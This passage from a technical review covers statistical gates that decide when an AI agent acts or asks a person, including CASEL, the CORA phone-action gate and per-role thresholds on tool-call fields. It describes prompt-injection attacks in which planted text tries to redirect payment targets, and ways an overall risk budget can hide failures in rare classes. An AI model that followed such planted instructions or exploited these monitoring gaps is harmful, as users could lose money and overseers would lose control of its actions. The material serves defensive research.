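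| Snell and colleagues | 100% | 0.32 to 0.34 |
| Chen and colleagues | 84.1% to 84.4% | – |
| Shi and colleagues | 92.5% to 95.9% | 0.08 to 0.14 |

The first method left most of the budget unused, and the second fell short of the promised 90%. The new method uses the n sorted calibration losses to divide the range of possible losses into n + 1 bins. If the cases are independent and no losses tie, every way of distributing the next m losses among these bins is equally likely. The method samples many of these distributions, sets each loss to the upper limit of its bin, and computes the tail measure for each sample. The bound is the 90th percentile of the results.

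The last bin ends at B, so the largest consequence matters here too. With 200 calibration cases and 500 new ones, there is a 71% chance that at least one new loss exceeds every calibration loss, and the method counts each such loss as B. The losses in the tests were shares of missed pixels or labels, which vary smoothly between 0 and 1. An agent that almost always does no harm but occasionally loses $10,000 is a much harder case.

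No method avoids this problem, because the data contain few examples of the errors the operator most wants to limit. *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (2026) makes the same point about its own method, which adjusts the threshold as losses arrive.

### CASEL: consequence in the score of a simulated agent

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *CASEL*, put the consequence into the score and let the agent's software choose among several kinds of check. CASEL sits between an agent and its tools. For each proposed tool call, it estimates a failure probability p̂, which it calibrates on past cases, and a consequence

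ĉ = base severity of the tool × scope factor, limited to between 0 and 1.

The base severity is fixed in advance from facts an auditor can check, such as whether the tool can write data, what privileges it has and whether it moves money. The scope factor depends on the particular call, including how many records it affects, how much money it moves and how hard it is to undo. A payment tool with a base severity of 0.4 would get ĉ = 0.8 for a payment large enough to have a scope factor of 2.

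Reversibility does not change ĉ. It determines which checks are available. CASEL can rehearse a reversible change in a sandbox, a copy of the system where mistakes do no damage, but an irreversible one has to go to automatic verification or human approval. For each available option m, the software computes

J(m) = γₘ·p̂·ĉ + the cost of option m,

where γₘ is the share of failures that remain after the check, and chooses the option with the lowest J. Direct execution has γ = 1 and no cost. With two options, this is Chow's rule with a fallible reviewer.

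The simulation used no language model. In each of 20 runs with different random seeds, Zhang and colleagues generated 40,000 actions for calibration and 6,000 test tasks of 20 actions each, or 120,000 test actions. Of these, 58% only read data, 28% were reversible and 14% were irreversible. The irreversible actions had consequences between 0.55 and 1, and most of those that only read data had consequences between 0.02 and 0.20. The software received noisy estimates of both p and c.

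A task counted as harmful if at least one action with a true consequence of 0.45 or more failed. Total harm is the sum of the consequences of all failed actions in a task. Apart from the agent that never checks, every rule below had the same computing budget for checks:

| Rule | Harmful tasks | Mean total harm | Tasks with no failure | Actions sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 32.76% | 0.428 | 29.48% | 0% |
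| Rank by p̂ | 14.75% | 0.184 | 48.79% | 6.9% |
| Rank by ĉ | 4.38% | 0.136 | 43.54% | 13.8% |
| Rank by p̂·ĉ | 5.82% | 0.120 | 46.26% | 12.6% |
| CASEL | 7.02% | 0.123 | 47.01% | 8.7% |
| CASEL, verification only | 15.53% | 0.194 | 46.56% | 0% |
| CASEL with a harm budget per task | 11.82% | 0.167 | 45.82% | 4.3% |

CASEL halved the share of harmful tasks compared with ranking by uncertainty. Slightly fewer tasks finished with no failures at all, because CASEL used fewer checks on mistakes that hardly mattered.

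But most of this improvement came from using the consequence at all rather than from CASEL's cost formula. The simple p̂·ĉ rule had fewer harmful tasks and slightly less total harm than CASEL, but it sent 45% more actions to a person. These additional approvals, about 78 per 100 tasks, avoided 1.2 harmful tasks, or one for roughly every 65 approvals. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad a harmful task is compared with the burden of an approval. When Zhang and colleagues included human attention in the matched budget, the two rules were nearly tied, with total harm of 0.126 for p̂·ĉ and 0.123 for CASEL.

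The available checks mattered as much as the ranking. When CASEL could only use automatic verification, the share of harmful tasks rose to 15.53%, slightly higher than with the uncertainty ranking and all the checks.

#### The threshold test

Zhang and colleagues also describe a statistical limit on direct execution. An operator lists K thresholds in advance and accepts τ only if

R̂(τ) + √( ln(K/δ) / (2n_τ) ) ≤ ε.

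R̂(τ) is the average weighted loss among the n_τ calibration actions that the agent would execute directly, and ε is the limit on that average. The procedure is learn then test with a Hoeffding bound and a Bonferroni correction. The calibration uses one random action per task to keep the cases independent.

The main comparison did not use this limit. In a separate test with 40,000 calibration tasks, 20 thresholds and δ = 0.1, the true risk never exceeded ε, but the rule was very conservative. CASEL without a limit had a true risk of 0.0048, yet the test approved it only for ε of at least 0.015. At ε = 0.014, the test accepted a stricter threshold, and below that it accepted none. With 160,000 tasks, it accepted a threshold in all 20 runs at ε = 0.009 and in 8 of them at ε = 0.008.

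Much of this comes from the choice of bound. The square-root term was about 0.010, twice the risk being measured. With the sharper Hoeffding-Bentkus p-value and the original 40,000 tasks, a measured risk of 0.0048 would be low enough to approve CASEL with no limit at an ε of about 0.0063.

#### The failed budget for each task

CASEL has an optional ledger that adds up p̂·ĉ over the actions the agent executes directly in a task. If the next action would take the total above a fixed budget, the software must check that action instead of executing it directly. The expected harm from directly executed actions provably stays within the budget if each entry is at least the true expected harm of its action.

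In the simulation, the ledger raised the share of harmful tasks from 7.02% to 11.82% with the same amount of computing. Once the budget ran out, the software had to check every later action in the task, even those with almost no risk, which left fewer checks for dangerous actions elsewhere.

The condition in the proof also failed, because the ledger's entries were too low for 54% of directly executed actions, as expected of estimates that are right only on average. Actual harm from direct execution exceeded a budget of 0.04 by 10% and one of 0.08 by 2%. The ledger also omitted the harm that remained after checks, which averaged 0.086 per task, more than the entire budget of 0.08.

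#### Wrong estimates and assumed checks

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of wrong inputs. Halving every p̂ raised the share of harmful tasks under CASEL from 7.02% to 16.6%, and halving every ĉ raised it to 18.8%. CASEL made fewer checks in both cases because it compares p̂·ĉ with fixed costs. A threshold calibrated on recorded losses would have corrected for either change. CASEL still had fewer harmful tasks than the uncertainty ranking, which had 23.4% and 25.9% at the same cost, and it stayed within 0.6 percentage points of the simple p̂·ĉ rule.

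Another test made the user's intention unclear in 10% of actions. Verification and sandboxes cannot fix these mistakes, because the agent correctly executes something the user did not want. The share of harmful tasks fell to 8.4% when CASEL could ask a clarifying question if a separate ambiguity signal was high. Without that signal, the share was 18.5% for CASEL with the same amount of compute and 16.4% for the p̂·ĉ rule.

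All of these results depend on how well the checks work, which Zhang and colleagues assumed. They set verification to remove 58% of failures, sandboxes 85% and human approval 96%. When they halved the effectiveness of every check, the share of harmful tasks under CASEL tripled to 21.0%, compared with 24.3% for the uncertainty ranking. They plan to estimate the real figures on agent benchmarks.

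## Harm per proposed action and harm per executed action

CASEL's threshold test limits the average harm per action an agent executes, whereas the conformal risk control budgets in the earlier examples limit the harm per action it proposes. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, executes 100 without asking and asks about the rest, and 10 of the 100 do harm. The executed-harm rate is 10 out of 1,000 proposed actions, or 1%, while the selective risk is 10 out of 100 executed actions, or 10%.

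The two rates are linked by the share of proposals that the agent executes:

selective risk = executed-harm rate / share executed.

Limiting harm per proposed action to α guarantees only that harm per executed action is at most α divided by the share of proposals the agent executes. If α is 1%, up to 2% of executed actions can be harmful when the agent executes half of its proposals, and up to half can be harmful when it executes 2% of them.

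The difference between the two rates matters most when the score is poor. In the office example, 30 of the 999 past actions were harmful. With a score no better than chance, the agent met a budget of 1% harm per proposed action only by acting less often, on 32% of its proposals. About 3% of the actions it executed were harmful, the same rate as if it had never asked.

An operator can use the executed-harm rate (harm per proposed action) to estimate the damage to expect from a given workload, while the bookkeeper can use selective risk (harm per executed action) to judge how far to trust an action that went ahead without review. Both measures can fall without the agent becoming any safer. An agent that makes hundreds of reckless proposals, all of which go to a person, lowers its executed-harm rate, and one that runs hundreds of extra harmless searches lowers both.

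### CORA: a gate for phone actions

*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applied conformal risk control to agents that tap, type and swipe on a phone. Before each step, a model called the Guardian takes the user's goal, the screen, the recent history and the proposed action as input, and outputs a risk score s between 0 and 1. The Guardian is a 9-billion-parameter vision-language model with a small added output layer. Feng and colleagues trained it on 1,588 labelled steps, with harmful steps weighted three times as heavily as safe ones.

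The agent executes the step if s ≤ τ. Otherwise, a second model, the Diagnostician, explains the risk and picks one of three interventions: ask the user to confirm, tell the agent to reconsider, or abort. In one example, the agent was about to press a one-tap purchase button in an app store, and CORA asked the user first. A rule called Goal-Lock, which is meant to stop malicious pop-ups from redirecting the agent, fixes the user's goal at the start and treats text on the screen as evidence, never as instructions.

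The calibration is standard conformal risk control, with a loss of 1 when the agent executes a harmful step and 0 otherwise, so it bounds the executed-harm rate, which is the share of all proposed steps that are both executed and harmful. But the paper tells users that α = 0.01 ensures that "no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful", which is a claim about selective risk, the share of executed steps that are harmful. At that setting, up to 1.1% of autonomous actions can be harmful if the agent executes 90% of its steps, and up to 10% if it executes 10%.

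#### The Phone-Harm results

Feng and colleagues also built a benchmark, Phone-Harm. It has 150 harmful tasks in 29 apps, divided equally between harmful requests from the user, malicious text on the screen and mistakes by the agent, along with 150 harmless tasks. These are some of the results on the harmful tasks:

| Agent | Harm rate | Harm rate among executed steps | "Goal achievement" | Steps sent to an intervention |
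|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.40% | 0.34% | 37.50% | 0.80% |
| AutoGLM | 3.58% | 6.42% | 44.44% | 1.58% |
| AutoGLM with a keyword filter | 24.37% | 22.59% | 47.47% | 46.15% |
| AutoGLM with a second model as critic | 4.30% | 7.97% | 46.46% | 3.85% |
| CORA | 4.37% | 5.34% | 79.80% | 19.23% |

(The setup section identifies "GPT-5" as the smaller GPT-5 mini.)

CORA has a somewhat higher harm rate and twice the goal achievement, but higher goal achievement isn't clearly good on a set of harmful tasks. The appendix defines it as the share of steps that the agent executes, whether or not they help to complete the task.

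The figures don't fit the definitions well either. An agent with no gate should execute everything it proposes and score 100%. Six of the eight values in the full comparison are exact multiples of 1/99, which suggests they were calculated over tasks instead of steps. The harm rate among executed steps can't be lower than the rate among all steps, but it is for three of the eight agents, including GPT-5. So the table is weak evidence that CORA gets more done than the other agents.

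The Phone-Harm result is also weak evidence about the guarantee. People wrote the tasks independently of the calibration data, so exchangeability does not hold and the guarantee does not cover them. If the budget was 5%, as in the paper's other tests, the harm rate of 4.37% was within it, but the rate among executed steps exceeded it.

CORA stopped 0.42% of steps on the 150 harmless tasks. On 20 ordinary tasks from another benchmark, AndroidWorld, it completed 8, compared with 6 for AutoGLM alone and 11 for GPT-5.

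On a third benchmark, MobileRisk, Feng and colleagues report an F1 score of 66% for CORA and 19% for the critic. F1 combines the share of harmful cases a system catches with the share of its alarms that are right. The reported rates imply that about half of the cases were harmful in CORA's test, but about 5% in the critic's. CORA's F1 would be about 14% if 5% of the cases were harmful, because it raised an alarm on 54% of the safe cases. The critic's F1 would be about 41% if half of the cases were harmful.

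#### Harm that returned after the gate

The paper's best evidence on calibration comes from 1,075 held-out steps with a 5% budget. At the chosen threshold of 0.952, the agent executed 89.95% of steps, and the executed-harm rate, measured over all steps, was 2.42%. Selective risk, the harm rate among executed steps only, was therefore about 2.7%. Without Goal-Lock, the threshold had to fall to 0.378 to stay within the budget, and the executed-harm rate was still higher, at 4.19%.

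In a separate test of the Diagnostician, however, the same threshold gave a harm rate of 5.67%, which was over the budget, and the agent executed 93.30% of steps. If both tests used the same 1,075 steps, the agent executed 36 more steps in the second test, and 35 of those were harmful. This would happen if the Diagnostician had let some of the rejected actions through.

Such a result wouldn't contradict the theorem, which assumes that the agent never executes a rejected action. If a system can reconsider and then act, its operator has to calibrate the whole system, using a loss that counts harm from every action the system eventually executes.

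### A loss for selective risk

To deliver what CORA's text promises, the calibration has to control a ratio whose denominator changes with the threshold. The condition that selective risk is at most α is the same as

P(wrong and executed) ≤ α·P(executed).

Moving everything to the left and adding α to both sides turns this into a limit on an expected loss:

E[ 1{wrong and executed} − α·1{executed} + α ] ≤ α.

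The expression in brackets can take only three values:

| What the agent does | Loss |
|---|---|
| Executes a right action | 0 |
| Asks | α |
| Executes a wrong action | 1 |

Asking now carries a loss of α, because the agent may be holding back a right action that would have lowered the error rate. Conformal risk control requires a loss that never falls as τ rises. This loss rises from α to 1 when τ passes the score of a wrong action, but it falls from α to 0 when τ passes the score of a right one, so it is not monotone.

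The observed error rate moves up and down in the same way. Suppose that only the second-lowest-scoring of the 20 lowest-scoring actions is wrong. As τ rises to include all 20, the error rate among executed actions goes from 0% to 50% and then falls gradually to 5%. It therefore meets a 10% target at first, then exceeds it, then meets it again.

### How conformal risk control fails on this loss

Suppose a score carries no information, half of all proposals are wrong, and the target for selective risk is 10%. Every threshold that lets the agent act then has a selective risk of 50%, so the agent should always ask.

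Conformal risk control usually gets this right. With the new loss, its test passes if the agent would execute at least 9 actions with no mistakes, at least 19 with one mistake, and so on. In about one calibration set in 500, the nine lowest-scoring actions all happen to be right. The method then sets a threshold that lets the agent act, and half of the actions it executes are wrong. The same can happen with an error rate of 90% or 99%, though less often, so the error rate among executed actions can be arbitrarily close to 100%.

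The problem barely shows in the expected loss, which exceeds α by only 0.4 times the share of actions executed. That share is tiny because the agent nearly always asks.

With other losses that are not monotone, the expected loss itself can be far over the budget. Aldirawi and colleagues analyse an example in which an operator chooses among m settings that are all equally bad. Each causes a loss of 1 with probability p, independently of the others, and a final setting is perfectly safe. If q is the chance that one bad setting looks safe on the calibration data, the expected loss is

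p·(1 − (1 − q)^m).

With 20 calibration cases, a budget of 20% and p = 50%, q is only 0.13%. The expected loss is still 6% with 100 bad settings, 36% with 1,000 and almost exactly 50% with 10,000, because the search continues until a bad setting passes calibration by chance. Neighbouring thresholds on a single score are much less dangerous because their losses are nearly the same, but a search over many prompts and models could resemble this example more closely.

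### Forcing the loss to be monotone

The most direct fix is to replace the loss at each threshold τ with the largest loss at that threshold or any stricter one. The new loss never decreases as τ increases, so the ordinary guarantee applies to it. The guarantee also covers the original loss, which is never larger than the new one.

This repair is useless for selective risk. A right action has a loss of α while the agent asks about it, and the repair keeps that loss at α once the agent executes the action. The average loss therefore can't fall below α, and the allowance for the unseen case pushes the total over the limit. As a result, the agent must always ask, even if it has never made a mistake.

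A less cautious version applies the same idea to the average loss instead of to each case. The operator raises τ from the strictest setting and stops when the average first becomes too high. The guarantee holds only asymptotically, as the number of cases grows without limit.

### Stability in place of monotonicity

Angelopoulos keeps the loss as it is and measures how much the choice of threshold depends on any single case. The measure compares two average losses over the same n + 1 cases. In the first, the loss on each case comes from a threshold chosen using the other n cases. In the second, the losses all come from one threshold chosen using all n + 1 cases. The rule for choosing thresholds is β-stable if the first average exceeds the second by at most β in expectation. If the second average is at most α in expectation, a threshold chosen from n cases has an expected loss of at most α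 + β on a new case. For monotone losses, conformal risk control has a β of zero.

For selective risk, the rule picks the most permissive threshold at which the observed error rate among executed cases is at most α. Let K be the largest number of places that this cut-off moves in the ranking when one case is removed. Angelopoulos proves that the rule is stable with

β = 2·max(α, 1 − α)·E[K]/(n + 1).

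K tends to be small when the score ranks cases well, because the running error rate crosses α quickly and adding or removing one case hardly moves the crossing point. K can be large when the running error rate stays just above α for a long stretch, because removing one mistake can bring the rate down to α or below across the whole stretch.

He tested this on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with a classifier that could decline to answer. The target was 90% accuracy on the images it answered, with 1,000 images for calibration and 100 repetitions. He estimated β at 0.006 by resampling the calibration data. Accuracy was slightly below 90% with the uncorrected rule and slightly above 90% with a version corrected for β.

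The theorem limits the loss, however, and a limit on the loss is not yet a limit on selective risk. An expected loss of at most α + β means that

P(wrong and executed) ≤ α·P(executed) + β,

so selective risk is at most α + β divided by the share executed. The paper's bound on selective accuracy leaves out this division and subtracts β alone. The example with the uninformative score shows that the division is necessary, because β there shrinks towards zero as n grows, while half of the executed actions remain wrong. With β = 0.006, the correction is 1.2 percentage points for an agent that executes half of its proposals and 12 points for one that executes 5%.

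### A correction for searching many thresholds

The finite-sample theory by Aldirawi and colleagues needs no estimate of stability. For any loss between 0 and B, and with independent cases, the expected loss exceeds α by at most

D = B·√( log(2m) / (2n) ) + B / ( 2·√( 2n·log(2m) ) ).

With B = 1 and 100 candidate thresholds, D is 0.056 for 1,000 cases, 0.018 for 10,000 and 0.0056 for 100,000. Doubling the number of thresholds hardly changes D. Aldirawi and colleagues construct cases in which the excess is of order √(log m / n), so this rule has no better general rate.

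An operator can get an exact guarantee by aiming for α − D instead of α, but only if always asking has an expected loss of at most α − D. The selective-risk loss fails this condition because always asking has an expected loss of exactly α. The operator can instead use a stricter target *a* in the loss, which limits selective risk to *a* plus D divided by the share of proposals executed. With 10,000 cases and half of all proposals executed, a target of 6.4% guarantees a selective risk of at most 10%. If the agent executes only a tenth of proposals, the added term is 18 percentage points, so no target can guarantee 10%.

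Aldirawi and colleagues compared the methods on an object-detection task with a different non-monotone loss, 2,500 calibration images and 3,000 random splits:

| Method | Splits with test risk above the target | Average number of objects listed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard conformal risk control | 48% | 5.1 |
| Monotone loss | 2% | 12.6 |
| Budget lowered by D | 1% | 8.7 |

The correction for stability had little effect here, and 45% of splits were above the target. The first row is consistent with the guarantee, which holds only on average. Lowering the budget by D gave something close to a high-probability guarantee.

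### Testing only the executed actions

Learn then test avoids the problem of the changing denominator. For each threshold, Angelopoulos and colleagues discard the cases in which the system would have abstained and test the error rate among the rest. Given which cases remain, errors are independent and each case is wrong with probability equal to the selective risk, so the exact binomial p-value applies, with no correction to divide by the share of actions executed.

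An agent that would have executed 100 of 1,000 calibration actions passes a 10% target at 95% confidence only if at most four of those 100 are mistakes. The agent with ten mistakes is far from passing, although its observed selective risk is exactly 10%. With no mistakes, 29 executed actions are enough to pass.

Angelopoulos and colleagues also used ImageNet, with 5,000 images for calibration and 45,000 for checking. They set a 15% limit on the error rate among answered images, with 90% confidence. They left out every threshold at which the classifier would have answered fewer than 25 calibration images. Otherwise a fixed sequence could end at its first step, because a threshold with 14 or fewer answers fails the test even if every answer is correct.

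In the later ImageNet comparison with 1,000 calibration images, Angelopoulos found that learn then test was the most conservative of the three methods and that its results varied more between repetitions. This is partly because its guarantee is stronger.

### How much asking a target requires

No calibration method can make up for an agent that is wrong too often. Kotte gives a minimum for how often any system must abstain to meet a limit on selective risk. Let μ be the average loss if the agent executed everything, M the largest possible loss and u the share executed. The executed actions contribute at most α·u to μ, and the others at most M·(1 − u). Hence μ ≤ α·u + M·(1 − u), and the share of questions must satisfy

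1 − u ≥ (μ − α)/(M − α).

Only a score that ranks nearly all the worst cases last can reach this minimum. If the score carries no information, the agent must ask every time whenever μ exceeds α. A limit on the executed-harm rate is far easier to meet. With a perfect score and losses that are all 0 or 1, the agent needs to ask about only a fraction μ − α of all cases. With an uninformative score, it can still act on a randomly chosen fraction α/μ of its proposals.

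The table applies these formulas to three of Kotte's error levels, with a 10% limit and M = 1. The first two are for finding names in news text, and the third is for factual questions, averaged over five models:

| Task | μ | Selective risk, best score | Selective risk, useless score | Executed harm, best score | Executed harm, useless score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, 72-billion-parameter model | 24% | Ask 15.6% | Ask 100% | Ask 14% | Ask 58% |
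| Names, 3-billion-parameter model | 42% | Ask 35.6% | Ask 100% | Ask 32% | Ask 76% |
| Factual questions | 80.4% | Ask 78.2% | Ask 100% | Ask 70.4% | Ask 88% |

(The executed-harm columns treat each loss as 0 or 1, although the loss for names can also take values in between.)

The two limits differ slightly when the score is good and greatly when it is bad. An operator who doesn't trust the score learns more from a limit on selective risk, because the agent cannot meet it by executing a random sample of its proposed actions.

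This explains why better statistical bounds added so little across Kotte's 716 combinations. The betting test certified a threshold in 82% of the combinations whose losses had low variance and in 1.3% of the rest. Raising the permitted error rate helped more. At 40%, at least one method certified a threshold for 28% of the combinations on names and 13% of those on factual questions. Stronger models make fewer mistakes, which lowers μ and therefore the minimum amount of asking.

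For the same reason, moving to harder work after calibration is dangerous. When Kotte calibrated on one dataset and tested on another with base error rates of 40% to 84%, the error rate among the answers given exceeded the 10% target in 14 of 16 cases.

He also proves that if conditions can change in any way, a system that learns outcomes only for the cases it answers can't guarantee its error rate and still answer with positive probability. The problem already arises at its first answer, before it has seen any outcome under the new conditions. A monitor that also learned the outcomes of unanswered cases stayed within the target in all 16 transfers. For the office agent, this is another reason to record whether the actions that went to the bookkeeper would have been right.

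### Certifying the share executed as well

An agent can meet a limit on selective risk even if it rarely acts. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Yu and Liu, 2026) guarantees with probability 1 − δ that, simultaneously, selective risk is at most α, the share of cases executed is at least a chosen minimum π, and the policy's overall value is at least a reported amount. The value is the average benefit from executed cases minus a penalty for those not executed.

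For each candidate threshold, the method computes A·(L − α) for every calibration case, where A is 1 if the system acts and 0 otherwise, and L is the loss. If the mean of this quantity is at most zero, selective risk is at most α, so a threshold passes the first test if an upper confidence bound on the mean, which adapts to the observed variance, is at most zero. The second test uses a binomial confidence bound to check that the system acts in at least a share π of cases. Among the thresholds that pass both tests, the method picks the one with the highest guaranteed value. If none passes, it reports that the target is infeasible.

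A certified minimum share also lets an operator convert a budget on the executed-harm rate into a limit on selective risk.

The method found a feasible threshold in 150 of 480 runs on synthetic data, and it stayed within its limits in all 150. On COCO photographs, where the loss was the share of wrongly labelled pixels, it could certify answering a share of images 22 percentage points higher than a method based on Hoeffding's bound could. On ImageNet, its risk bounds were about ten times tighter than those of a comparable valid method when the classifier answered few images, but no tighter when the classifier answered the most.

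The gains depend on losses varying little among the executed cases. On ADE20K, another image collection, Yu and Liu scored each image as either right or wrong. The losses varied more, and the method certified a share 4.3 points lower than the Hoeffding method.

The joint guarantee also needs at least 32·log(32m/δ)/π proposals, which is 3,027 for m = 20 thresholds, 95% confidence (δ = 0.05) and a minimum share of π = 10%. Learn then test with a Bonferroni correction over the same 20 thresholds can certify a 10% limit on selective risk from 57 executed actions without a mistake. If the agent executes one in five proposals, that takes about 285 proposals. An operator who mainly needs to trust the executed actions can start with this simpler test and count how often the agent acts.

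## Separate budgets for irreversible actions and for several risks

The executed-harm rate and selective risk both average over many kinds of action. If 1% of the office agent's actions are harmful, those actions could be misfiled notes or payments to the wrong account. An operator who would tolerate the first but not the second can sort actions into classes, called strata, and give each class its own threshold and budget. The operator might accept a 5% error rate on searches but only 0.1% on payments.

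### A threshold for each class

The operator runs conformal risk control once per class. If class r has n_r past cases and every loss is 0 or 1, its threshold is the largest one for which

(harmful actions executed in class r + 1)/(n_r + 1) ≤ α_r.

The earlier proof applies to the cases within each class. It requires the next payment to be exchangeable with past payments, but the mix of payments and searches can change.

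*Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* (2026) proves a general version for classes that do not overlap. The largest possible loss B can differ between classes, so a rare $100,000 contract increases the number of cases needed only for its own class. B must be a true upper limit, not just the largest loss in the calibration set, because the next loss could be larger.

### How an overall budget hides a rare class

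Suppose class r makes up a share p_r of all cases, and V_r is the executed-harm rate within it. The overall rate is the sum of p_r·V_r over all classes. No term in the sum is negative, so if the overall rate is at most α, each term is too:

p_r·V_r ≤ α, and therefore V_r ≤ α/p_r.

The rate in class r reaches this limit when all the harm falls in that class.

Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, applied this bound to the separate fields of a tool call, such as the account and the amount in a payment. In their data, 12% of fields named a target, meaning a recipient or an account to pay. An overall budget of 1% therefore allows a rate of 1%/0.12, or about 8%, among targets. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) likewise warns that, for selective risk, a single threshold can keep the largest group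 within the budget while a small group exceeds it, and that the overall figure doesn't reveal this.

The operator would have to set an overall budget of 0.12% to hold targets to 1%. Rahman and colleagues prove that no looser overall budget is enough if the records show only how much went wrong in each call. They construct two situations with the same scores and the same overall losses, but with every error in a target in the first and none in the second. The operator cannot tell them apart, so the rule has to be strict enough for the first even when the second is true.

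If the operator can tell from the records which field was wrong, one threshold can protect targets. The operator assigns a loss of 1/0.12 to each wrong target and zero to every other error, so the average loss equals the error rate among targets. But the threshold that makes payment accounts safe then also applies to the text of every email, a problem that separate thresholds avoid.

### Role-stratified control of tool calls

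Rahman and colleagues gave each field one of six roles, including target, credential, command and content. An email that the agent reads may reasonably influence the content of a reply, but it should not determine who gets paid. Their score compares each field with the untrusted text the agent has read and with the user's request, and is higher when the field looks more like the untrusted text. If a field's score is above the threshold for its role, the software restores a trusted value if one exists, and otherwise stops or asks a person.

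The test used recorded runs of six models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-7B. The runs came from AgentDojo and InjecAgent, two benchmarks in which an attacker plants instructions in the text the agent reads. A violation is a field that the planted text changed against the user's wishes and that the software let through. Because the runs were recordings, no agent could try another route after a block.

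The first comparison was with single thresholds that Rahman and colleagues calibrated to a 1% budget for targets. They tried four losses: a plain average, one with more weight on risky roles, one with more weight on rare roles, and one based on the riskiest field. Each exceeded 1% on at least one model, with worst rates between 3.2% and 21.2%. One of them completed only 0.4% of tasks on one model. Separate thresholds kept violations between 0.0% and 0.3% on all six, but completed just 9.4% to 14.9% of tasks. (All five rules used a diagnostic score that had access to the attacker's text.)

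The main comparison used a score that a real system could compute:

| Rule | Attacked runs where a high-risk field got through | Tasks completed if software stops flagged calls | Tasks completed if it restores values | Harmless fields changed or blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 39.7% | 35.1% | 35.1% | 0% |
| Block whole calls | 1.0% | 22.0% | 27.2% | 44.8% |
| Labels on untrusted data | 2.1% | 22.2% | 27.5% | 30.4% |
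| Fixed threshold on each field | 2.1% | 27.2% | 32.3% | 6.6% |
| One conformal threshold | 6.0% | 27.4% | 35.0% | 16.4% |
| One conformal threshold per role | 0.0% | 9.9% | 25.2% | 30.6% |

(The second, third and fourth rows are simplified imitations of published defences.)

Separate thresholds stopped every attack in the test but disrupted a great deal of useful work. The fixed threshold let through 2.1% of attacks but interfered with only about a fifth as many harmless fields. The comparison with the single conformal threshold is also uneven, because that rule had an overall budget of 10%, while the separate budgets for targets and credentials were 1% or 2%.

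Some of the lost work may come from the score. With 145 to 531 target fields per calibration set and no tied scores, conformal risk control at a 1% budget should produce a violation rate of at least 0.5% whenever acting on everything would exceed the budget. The measured rates were lower, likely because of ties, since a threshold can't separate fields with the same score and has to exclude the whole group. A finer score might allow more actions within the same budget.

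#### Dilution within a class

Attacks were far more common in this test than in most offices, affecting 85% to 94% of target fields. The violation rate among all targets is the share attacked times the share of those attacks that succeed. If attackers reach only 1% of target fields, the violation rate stays within a 1% budget even when every attack succeeds.

The remedy is to stratify once more and calibrate on attacked fields alone. The budget then limits the share of attacks that succeed, however common attacks are. In the InjecAgent runs with GPT-4o mini, a single threshold with a 10% budget had an overall violation rate of 2.9% but let through every attacked target.

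#### Results under changed conditions

Rahman and colleagues then kept the thresholds fixed and changed the attacks, the models or the tools. One test had eight new combinations of attack and model. Another calibrated on three of AgentDojo's four tool collections and tested on the fourth, for 24 combinations of model and collection. The budget for targets was 2% throughout:

| Thresholds | New attacks and models: within budget | New tools: within budget | New tools: harmless fields affected |
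|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, single | 65.6% | 14 of 24 | 9.3% |
| Conformal, single | 57.5% | 12 of 24 | 38.6% |
| Fixed, one per role | 100% | 19 of 24 | 33.0% |
| Conformal, one per role | 100% | 24 of 24 | 42.2% |

In the first test, fixed thresholds per role did as well as conformal ones, so the whole improvement came from separating the roles. With new tools, conformal thresholds stayed within budget more often than fixed ones but also interfered with more harmless fields. The budget was not guaranteed to hold there, because the new cases were not exchangeable with the old ones. After recalibration on the new attacks and models, conformal thresholds per role met the budget in 97.5% of cases and fixed ones in 89.4%.

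A further test removed most of the signal from the score. With an old single threshold, the violation rate among targets averaged 4.8% and reached 60% at worst. Thresholds recalibrated for each role kept the rate at or below 0.06%, but only by interfering with 84% of harmless fields.

### Classes with too few cases

Even if the agent did no harm in any of the n_r past cases from class r, the test for that class requires a budget α_r of at least 1/(n_r + 1), called the certifiability floor. A 1% budget therefore needs at least 99 past cases from that class, however many the operator has from other classes.

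Rahman and colleagues' data contained far too few credential fields, such as passwords. Each calibration split had between 0 and 22, depending on the model. The floor is 4.3% with 22 fields, 16.7% with 5, and 100% with none. The average floor across splits ranged from 6.7% for GPT-4o to 63.6% for Qwen2.5-7B.

They therefore pooled credentials with targets and commands. The pooled class had a floor of 0.14% to 0.49%, low enough for a 1% budget with every model, and no credential violations occurred in the tests. But the guarantee covers only the average over the pool, so a high violation rate among credentials can again be diluted by the other fields. For GPT-4o, the pool held about 500 fields, of which 8 to 22 were credentials. A 1% budget for the pool allows about 5 violations, which is a violation rate of 23% to 62% among credentials if they all fall on credentials.

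This is much weaker than the 6.7% that the same credential fields could support alone. If the data has the same mix of classes as actual use, pooling can never give a rare class a tighter guarantee than its own fields could. The smallest budget for a pool of N fields is 1/(N + 1). Dividing it by the rare class's share, n_r/N, gives at least 1/(n_r + 1), which is the smallest budget the class could support alone. Pooling lets the agent act on credentials because it handled targets and commands safely. That is reasonable if the score works equally well on all three, but that is hard to confirm with so few credential cases.

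A guarantee that holds with a stated confidence needs still more cases. With 95% confidence and a 1% budget, one class needs at least 299 harmless cases, but Rahman and colleagues had about 91 credential fields across all models. To ensure that every class meets its budget at once, they divide δ, the allowed chance that the guarantee fails, equally among the classes. With three classes, each then needs at least 408 harmless cases. They also tried dividing δ unequally, based on separate data, but this did no better.

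For a rare, dangerous class of actions, an operator can instead have the agent ask every time, or collect cases by having the agent propose such actions in a test system. The second option is sound only if the test cases resemble real ones.

### Drawing the classes by reversibility

The software has to be able to classify an action before it runs, and the operator has to fix the classes before looking at the calibration outcomes. Otherwise the operator could group the actions in whatever way made the past results look good. Narrow classes keep serious mistakes from being averaged with harmless actions, but they leave less data for each class. If an office splits 1,000 past actions equally among ten classes, each class has 100 and cannot support a budget below about 1%.

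Wrong labels also weaken the protection. The violation rate for targets rose to 1.9% when Rahman and colleagues gave 10% of fields a wrong role, and to 4.5% when they did so for 30%.

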